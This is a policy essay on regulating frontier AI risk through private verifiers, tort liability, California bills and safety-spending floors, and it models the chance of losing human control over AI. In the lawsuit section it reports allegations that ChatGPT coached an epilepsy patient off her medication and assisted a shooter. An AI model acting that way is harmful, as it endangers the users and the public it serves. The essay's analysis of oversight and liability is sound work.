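The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea of licensed private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), before the bills that use it. In their proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants and requires companies to buy oversight from private regulators it licenses. These regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government supervises them and withdraws the license of any that fail to deliver the outcome.

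Suppose the government limits the chance of a billion-dollar attack to 1 in 10,000 per year for each model. One private regulator might hire security experts to attack the cyber model for weeks. Another might install software that detects suspicious accounts. If both methods meet the limit, developers will choose the one that costs them less, and both regulators have a reason to invent a better method. Private regulators can also pay the salaries that the US pipeline agency couldn't match, and one firm could hold licenses in several countries.

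The scheme needs an outcome that the government can measure. A city could license private regulators of self-driving cars and count the crashes. For catastrophic risks from AI, the government would have to assess the private regulators' risk estimates, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from them.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system. A developer could join a licensed private body and follow its standards in return for protection from certain lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. If the government revoked the body's license for being lax, the developers it had certified would lose that protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation.

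How well that works depends on how likely the government is to notice. If a lenient body saves a developer $40 million by approving a release a month sooner, and losing the protection would cost it $200 million, the developer is better off with the lenient body unless the chance of revocation is above one in five.

### Whether verifiers would compete by being lenient

Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to large numbers of securities backed by home loans, and it later downgraded 83 percent of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Investors and banks misjudged house prices too, so that figure doesn't prove that the agencies were lenient on purpose. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn offer more direct evidence in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). They found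 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two that had dominated the market, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59 percent. The researchers also tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely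 that a factory met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill would shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits.

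Repeating the work would catch less leniency in AI than it did in Gujarat. A second tester could check whether the cyber model's filter blocks 990 of 1,000 malicious requests, but nobody can measure how many gangs will attack next year. Suppose an honest verifier assumes that there are twenty gangs and that half of them will get useful help from the model. The risk is then 20 × 0.5 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 200 a year, and the model fails the bill's benefit test. A verifier that assumed ten gangs would estimate the risk at 1 in 400, and the model would pass. The Under Secretary might find both assumptions reasonable.

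Events probably wouldn't expose the lenient verifier either. If it approved ten models that each carried a true risk of 1 in 200 a year, there would be an 86 percent chance of three years without a billion-dollar attack. The government could reduce the room for leniency by supplying a figure for the number of gangs and requiring every verifier to use it. This would also use the intelligence agencies' knowledge without having them review every model, which is what Gottheimer proposes.

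*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, warns that there may be too few verifiers, and compares the danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. More verifiers would shorten the wait, but would also make it easier for developers to find a lenient one if they can choose their own. A verifier with perhaps five very large developers as clients could lose a fifth of its income if one left.

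If the government assigned verifiers to developers, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, it could license more verifiers without giving developers more to choose from. Verifiers would then no longer compete to please clients, and Hadfield and Clark count on that competition to improve verification methods. The government could replace it by giving more work to verifiers whose results matched when someone else repeated their measurements. The Gujarat researchers did something similar in the second year of their experiment, when they began paying auditors partly for accuracy.

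## Courts deciding what reasonable care required

A private verifier's approval wouldn't necessarily protect the developer of the cyber model in court. If a gang used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue for negligence, and a jury could find that the developer should have done more than the verifier asked. The hospital wouldn't need a new AI law to bring this case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that US tort law, the mostly judge-made law on compensation for injuries, already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property.

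### The steps of a negligence claim

The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care. This duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it can cover a hospital that never bought the model. But the gang carried out the attack, and courts differ on whether a company must guard against other people's crimes. Some have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage. Whether the hospital's case reaches trial might therefore depend on the state.

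Breach means the developer failed to take reasonable care. The hospital would name a precaution, such as checking customers' identities, and argue that a careful developer would have taken it. If the judge lets the claim go ahead, the jury usually decides whether there was a breach.

To prove causation, the hospital must show a more than 50 percent chance that the precaution would have prevented the attack. The identity checks in the earlier example would halve the chance of a major attack, so the statistics alone are not quite enough. The hospital would need evidence about this particular gang, such as records showing that it opened its account with a stolen card that a check would have caught.

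The harm must also have been foreseeable. Courts now tend to excuse a company for a criminal's misuse of its product only if the company couldn't have foreseen the misuse. Developers have made that hard to argue by warning publicly about misuse. For example, a company whose safety framework lists cyberattacks can't easily claim that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", because judges sometimes declare a harm unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair.

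Finally, the hospital must show a kind of damage that the law compensates. Ruined equipment and injuries to patients qualify. Courts are more restrictive about emotional harm and purely financial losses, and there may be nobody who can sue when a model helps someone interfere with an election.

Some claims don't require proof of carelessness. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they rarely extend it to new activities. Developers face a more realistic risk from product liability, which is partly strict in many states, if courts accept that an AI system is a product.

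### The Learned Hand test

In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent when its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident.

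Suppose a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion incident from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent (0.0020 − 0.0005) × $10 billion, or $15 million, in expected harm a year. That is three times its cost, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the reduction in risk were a tenth as large, the safeguard would prevent only $1.5 million in expected harm a year, and the developer could leave it out. The table adds two cases in between.

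| Yearly chance with the safeguard | Expected harm prevented | Share of incidents prevented | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $15 million | 75% | Yes |
| 1 in 833 | $8 million | 40% | Yes |
| 1 in 667 | $5 million | 25% | Exactly balanced |
| 1 in 541 | $1.5 million | 7.5% | No |

A developer that omits a safeguard worth its cost is careless, even if the safeguard would prevent only 40 percent of incidents. But the developer may not have to pay damages, because a victim with no other evidence can't show that the safeguard would probably have stopped the incident that harmed them. Negligence law can therefore give developers too little reason to adopt worthwhile safeguards that fail more often than they work.

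Judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than giving them the formula, and the jurors weigh the cost and the danger themselves. Jurors are supposed to judge the decision by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, but they also know the accident happened. Suppose the safeguard would have prevented only 7.5 percent of incidents, but hindsight leads the jurors to put the original risk at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 500. They would then believe the safeguard could have prevented $15 million in expected harm and would find the developer negligent.

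### Why industry custom isn't enough

Hand had already considered a much simpler precaution, a radio, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugboats lost barges and their cargo in a storm that the crews might have avoided if they could have heard weather warnings. Tugs commonly had no working receiver, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the reasoning depended on the cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

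A frontier developer can't defend weak testing simply by proving that its competitors test as little. Industry custom carries more weight when a company falls short of it. If most developers check customers' identities before offering advanced cyber tools and one doesn't, a court will generally treat that as strong evidence of negligence.

A plaintiff would find it harder to show that a developer should have used a safeguard that no other company uses. A radio was cheap, and anyone could understand what it did. To assess a new method of monitoring AI models, the jury would need experts to estimate how many attacks it would have stopped. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of the leading experts have professional and social ties to the developers.

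Voluntary standards can also influence a court. Kierans and colleagues argue that the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, could carry legal weight for this reason. A company that never assessed its model's risks would probably have trouble explaining why it ignored such well-known guidance. But a jury deciding whether a filter that blocks 95 percent of malicious requests is good enough would need more than general advice to assess and manage risks.

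Breaking a statute is more serious, because a court may treat the violation as conclusive proof of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred to the people it protects. Plaintiffs in four suits against OpenAI make this argument using California's criminal law on encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The hospital could try a similar argument if the developer had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. But the gang directed every step of its attack, so the harm probably falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

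### Published promises as evidence

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over discussions of gun violence. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers considered the shooter a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter used a second one. The province also alleges that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for how its models should behave, told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions".

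The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, use the Model Spec differently. They allege that their daughter died because she followed a 25-day plan, designed by ChatGPT, to stop taking her seizure medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The parents conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". In terms of Hand's formula, they use the copyright rule as evidence that the burden of a similar medical rule would have been low.

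If this argument succeeds, companies might make their medical rules firmer, or make fewer firm rules of any kind. US rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't protect a promise the company published beforehand. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating their models' risks, because the records might later help a plaintiff. They suggest that a legislature could require these investigations, let developers use them as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for certain risks.

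Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite nuclear security research, based partly on work with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. That is plausible for a company whose records show it acted on the risks it found, but less reassuring for one whose managers rejected a precaution its staff recommended, as British Columbia alleges happened at OpenAI.

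In California, SB 53 still requires large developers to publish a framework. But wording it vaguely already lowers their risk of a penalty under the act, and would also give plaintiffs less to use against them in court.

### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

California's legislature tried to write a duty of reasonable care into an AI statute in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training and, before release, submit a statement confirming that it had taken reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026, but it left much of what counted as reasonable to be decided later.

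An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" instead of "reasonable care", which was harder on developers when the science was uncertain. Suppose the developer of the cyber model has tested it thoroughly and still can't tell whether the yearly chance of a major attack is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000. It may have taken all the care anyone could expect, but it can't offer much assurance that the model is safe. Wiener's August 2024 amendments, made after advice from industry, also removed the penalty of perjury and a proposed state agency for frontier models.

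Critics said that even reasonable care would require developers to be confident nobody could use their models to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that the standard didn't demand certainty and that existing law already held developers to it. The supporters' reading fits the ordinary meaning of negligence better, since a careful company isn't liable merely because an accident happened. But, as with New York's deleted ban, a developer could only have guessed before release what a court would accept.

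The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly to which models it covered. He argued that it singled out models by size, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings, and could create a false sense of security about smaller models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the written plan but dropped the general duty of care.

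### The case for and against relying on courts

Ball's (2025) draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would rely on courts more than regulators. It declares that the tort tradition is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern rapidly changing AI. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework, including criteria for stopping training or deployment. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty, but no agency would set the acceptable level of risk.

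Under the draft, courts would consider how a developer distributed its model and whether anyone had "material control" over it when the harm occurred, meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in that setting. The developer has material control when a gang uses the cyber model through the company's website, but loses the technical ability when thieves run a stolen copy. Whether the developer had control wouldn't settle the case, because the draft creates no presumption either way. A hospital could still argue that the developer had been careless in guarding the weights.

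For three years, states would be unable to impose new substantive duties on how developers train, test or release models in four areas, including the disclosure of safety assessments. This might block parts of laws like SB 53, but general negligence law would still apply.

The strongest reason to rely on courts is that they don't have to predict which safeguards a model will need. A jury can examine what a developer knew about a particular model and what precautions it could have taken. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence many judges in different states than a single agency. Liability can also give a developer a reason to go beyond the regulations when it knows about a danger that officials have missed.

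But a claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from its consumer app the day after she died, so any judgment in her case will concern a model that was no longer offered in the app when her parents sued. Most viable claims also end in settlement, which compensates the victims but doesn't show other developers what a court would have required.

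Lawsuits may not recover the full losses from a catastrophe, because judges sometimes limit liability when they consider an enormous award unfair, and a company can't pay more than it has. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, went bankrupt in October after struggling for revenue and facing several suits over minors' deaths. A cyberattack could cause far larger losses than those suits involved.

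The effect of liability also depends on each company's own estimate of the danger. If five developers have equally dangerous models, four may estimate the risk correctly and hold back while the fifth underestimates it and releases its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues call this a form of winner's curse and consider it a strong reason to require certain precautions from every developer, whatever it believes about its own model. They conclude that courts should supplement regulators, and they would probably choose regulation if only one system were available.

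### What courts have ruled so far

Up to early December 2026, the main rulings in AI injury cases dealt with whether suits could go ahead, which court should hear them and what the public could see. They did not decide what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of a mother's suit over her 14-year-old son's suicide proceed against Character.AI's developer and Google. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Head Topics' *Parents Sue Google Over Teen's AI Search Use Before Suicide Plan* notes that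 Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits by teenagers' families.

The distinction between design and expression could be hard to apply to a chatbot, since its design determines what it writes. Google has argued in another case that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable for product liability (Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Plaintiffs can point to a California jury verdict that found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. In June 2026 the trial judge let the verdict stand because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) cautions that courts may treat language models differently and notes that Meta expects to win on appeal.

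Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. A state case concerns the killing and a federal case concerns his suicide, so two courts may examine the same events. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge to halt the federal case because of the state case, and that the judge refused in April 2026. Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the federal suit, quotes the judge as writing that federal courts frequently handle negligence and product liability questions, "especially about new technology". Juries in the two cases could reach different conclusions about the same safeguards.

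California has reduced that problem for some of its own cases. A February order coordinated twelve suits in San Francisco over ChatGPT's alleged psychological harm to users (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). But coordination within one state doesn't bind courts elsewhere. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, over how it designed and marketed ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

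The suits over mass shootings come closest to the hospital's case, because another person committed the crime. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). On 25 November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). It has also filed dozens of motions to dismiss suits by the Tumbler Ridge victims and their families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI may find it harder to argue in those suits that it couldn't have foreseen the shooting, because its staff had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier.

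On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions for details such as advice on making explosives. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed. The ruling doesn't make OpenAI liable, but it shows that a lawsuit can also make public what a model wrote, while SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of their own choosing.

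Courts can also order a specific safeguard before further harm occurs. In April 2026, a California judge temporarily required OpenAI to keep one man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The judge could act quickly because the order concerned one known user. An order to redesign the cyber model's filter would require much more technical evidence.

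### What compliance should count for in court

If someone sues a developer that has followed every regulation, the law could treat its compliance as a full defense, as grounds for presuming that it took reasonable care, or only as evidence for the jury to weigh. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that US courts normally treat compliance as evidence unless a legislature has decided otherwise.

Suppose a regulation on cyber models doesn't mention a $5 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $10 billion incident from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, and a developer follows the regulation but leaves out the safeguard. If victims always won in court, the developer's expected liability would be $20 million a year ($10 billion × 1/500). If adding the safeguard would protect the developer from liability, it saves money by adding it whenever victims would otherwise have more than a one in four chance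 of winning. The chances in the table are invented, and the calculation assumes that the developer could pay.

| Effect of compliance | What the jury can still decide | Victims' chance of winning | Expected liability per year | Does the developer add the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense | Whether the developer followed the regulation | None | $0 | No |
| Presumption of care | Whether strong evidence overcomes the presumption | 1 in 10 | $2 million | No |
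| Mere evidence | Whether a careful developer would have done more | 6 in 10 | $12 million | Yes |

A full defense gives developers certainty, because a company that satisfies the regulator can't then lose to a jury that wanted something else. It could also persuade companies to accept a strict standard they would otherwise resist. But it removes the financial reason to do more than the standard requires, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that safety practices could then stop improving while the field is still young.

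The effect of a presumption of reasonable care depends on how much proof the legislature requires to overcome it. Victims already have to prove negligence, so a presumption they can overcome with ordinary proof changes little. If they need "clear and convincing" evidence, a tougher standard that US courts use for some claims, they will lose many close cases. A large share of cases might be close because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain.

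If complying with a regulation is a full defense to liability, whoever wrote the regulation has the final say on what counts as adequate. That is easier to justify if an expert agency set the requirement and keeps it up to date. If the requirement is only that a developer follow its own framework, as in California, the company could limit its liability by promising little. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the defense to safeguards that an official had examined and approved, and by denying it to any developer that hid test results or knew of a danger the official had missed.

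## Requirements to spend on safety work

A regulator can approve only safeguards that already exist. A court can fault a developer for leaving out a known precaution, but would find it much harder to decide how much the developer should have spent looking for new ones. Some proposals address this with a funding requirement, which sets how much money or computing power a developer must devote to safety work but not what the work must achieve.

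In October 2023, three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen other academics called on AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. The group, which included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also wanted companies to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

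### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI had made a similar promise three months earlier. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the compute it had obtained so far, to be used over a four-year period. Compute means computing power, mostly the specialized chips that train and run models.

The team never received the promised computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its allocation was far below 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. A New Yorker investigation later put the share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model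 supervised a stronger one. In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, both of its leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI hadn't clearly fallen behind until it disbanded the team. If a developer put the same promise in its safety framework, California's Attorney General could in principle enforce it under SB 53, but would have trouble proving a breach before the four years were over.

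The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of what it has today will be 1.25 percent of what it has in four years. A legislature that wants safety research to keep pace with a company's growth has to set the minimum as a share of what the company spends each year.

### What developers disclose now

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures showing that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12 percent. Safety work included alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

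The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it isn't directly comparable with the third that the academics wanted, which was a share of money. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models, so safety could take up a larger share of the company's staff than of its compute. The company also classed work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, which lowers the figure. If such work had used another 10 percent of research compute, counting it as safety would have raised the share from 6 to 16 percent.

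Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like this one, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For now, the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The company also says in its stock market filing that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Outsiders have even less information. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes an attempt to estimate safety's share of research by having a language model sort the titles of companies' publications. A count of titles can't show what the work cost, and it depends on what each company chooses to publish. To enforce a spending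 minimum, an agency would first have to make companies keep separate accounts of safety spending, which they apparently don't do now.

### What a floor buys

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $12 billion a year and the law requires it to spend a third, or $4 billion, on safety. The public wants reliable evidence that the models won't escape the developer's control. How much the requirement achieves depends on how much that evidence costs to produce.

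| Cost of the safety result | Effect of a $4 billion floor |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | The developer must spend $3 billion more than the result requires |
| $10 billion | The developer can comply and still be $6 billion short |
| No known method at any price | The money pays for research, but nobody can promise that it will succeed |

The extra $3 billion in the first row might reduce some other risk, but a developer that already has the evidence it needs has little reason to spend the money well. Requiring the evidence itself would work better there, because the developer would look for the cheapest way to produce it. It would also work better in the second case, since the developer would have to spend the full $10 billion or keep the model off the market. In the third case, this requirement would ban the model until somebody found a method, without obliging anyone to look for one, while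 a spending floor would at least fund the search.

A legislature could combine a spending requirement with a required safety result. It could require a developer to spend $4 billion a year on safety work until an independent reviewer accepts its evidence that it has achieved the result, and then let the spending fall to whatever is needed to maintain it. But somebody has to define the result before the reviewer can assess the evidence, and they may not be able to define it sensibly until the research has shown what is possible.

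A floor can also reduce danger by slowing other research. If the developer now spends 5 percent of its budget on safety, it spends $11.4 billion on everything else. The floor would cut that by about 30 percent, to $8 billion, and dangerous abilities would probably arrive later even if the safety research produced no results. The developer could avoid the cut by raising its total budget to $17.1 billion, of which $5.7 billion would go to safety.

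In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed several ways to slow frontier development. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* would require a company to devote at least 25 percent of its compute to safety research and 70 percent to serving outside customers, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group would prefer to cap the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors. But it sees advantages in compute shares because auditors can measure them and a government can't easily use a uniform share to punish a company it dislikes. The group also worries that a cap on risk would reward companies for lowering near-term danger and give them too little reason to fund research that might take years to produce results.

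### Deciding what counts as safety work

The developer with the $12 billion budget could reach its $4 billion floor without changing what it does. It already spends $0.6 billion on research into controlling its models. It could also count the $1.4 billion it spends on training models to follow customers' instructions, the $1 billion on monitoring accounts for fraud and the $1 billion on finding errors before release. These three expenses have some connection with safety, but the developer would have paid for them anyway, because customers want models that work and the company wants to avoid losing money to fraud.

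A narrow definition would prevent much of this relabelling but could exclude useful work. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell and may also make it less likely to act against its user's wishes. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two when the company knows far more about the work.

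Its answer is to have auditors check whether the company has published the work. By default, the company would have to publish all results and code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any advance in capability was published. A company that used its safety compute to make its models more capable would therefore pay for all of the work but share the benefit with every competitor.

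Requiring companies to publish their code could also hurt the research, because safety researchers learn most from experiments on a company's newest models, and the company may keep those models out of experiments whose code it must publish. The group would therefore start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and adjust the rules before raising it to 25 percent. It also sees a competitive alternative in which companies keep the work private, while auditors check that it concerns safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's products.

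Even honest safety research can speed up capability. When the group modeled its proposal, it assumed that the 25 percent of compute reserved for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability. On that assumption, the safety floor would double the effective compute going into capability, from 5 percent of the total to 10 percent.

### Who gives up the computing power

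A company that moves compute into safety research has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between taking it from customers and from capability research.

In the model, one company starts with AI that can fully automate coding and, at full speed, takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. Its compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its 75 percent probability at full speed is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Most of the other inputs are also assumptions.

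Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. At the starting point, where 5 percent of compute goes to safety, half of the learning comes from watching the models the company already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. If *s* is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the rate of learning relative to the starting rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/5). Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about 21 percent, and raising it to 25 percent by about 62 percent.

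A regulator then divides the compute to minimize the chance of catastrophe. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late. Under a customer-funded rule, all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share, and capability research continues as before. The model contains no prices, so customers contribute by receiving less service.

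| Rule | Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.00% |
| Customer-funded, constant | 14.8% throughout | 57.68% |
| Customer-funded, with more at the start | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.01% |
| Best tested rule that can also cut capability research | Varies | 50.10% |

The last two rows differ by 0.91 percentage points, so the timing of the safety work matters much more here than whether capability research contributes. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger for the rest of the period. Taking compute from customers early also loses less revenue, because the models are weaker and there is less compute to sell.

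The 0.91-point gap applies if customers can't use the compute freed when capability research ends. If they can use all of it at once, the gap almost disappears, because slowing research would also delay that extra service. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If customers could lose 34.5 percent of their services instead of 11.5, a rule that also cut capability research would do up to 7.8 points better than one that cut only customer services.

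The answer can also depend on how the company already divides its compute. Under the 11.5 percent limit, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source of safety compute once it uses more than 64 percent of the company's compute, regardless of how much compute customers could use afterwards. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

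Even the best rule in the table leaves about a 50% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who believed the figures would hardly call that adequate, although the company would be complying fully. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the division, which rules out relabelling.

Gan tests what happens when safety work also advances capability. A regulator might have to fix constant shares before knowing how well safety research works. In the tested cases where safety work did not advance capability, such a rule came within 0.28 points of the best rule an informed regulator could have chosen from the same set. Where it did, the largest gap was 5.9 points, at the 11.5 percent limit when customers could use the freed compute. An agency setting a floor might therefore learn more from studying how much safety research helps capability than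 from trying to predict how productive that research will be.

### Changing the price of compute

A government could also influence safety by changing the price of compute, for example by taxing chips or subsidizing their use. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that compete to build the best AI. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The developer with better performance is more likely to win, but a disaster caused by any of them harms them all.

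A developer that spends compute *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety has performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β and safety *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance increase with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. *A* and *B* are constants.

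When the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies *s*, the odds of avoiding disaster, by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and *s* starts at 10 to 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling the compute lowers the odds to about 8.4 to 1, because the gain in performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A tax that makes developers buy less compute therefore reduces the risk. If θ is 0.5, doubling the compute raises the odds to about 11.9 to 1, so the same tax increases the risk.

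The condition is about how safe the systems are, and a developer can become safer while using less compute for safety. When θ is high, a higher price leads developers to cut performance more than safety. A regulator who looked only at the compute used for safety research could therefore mistake an improvement in safety for a decline.

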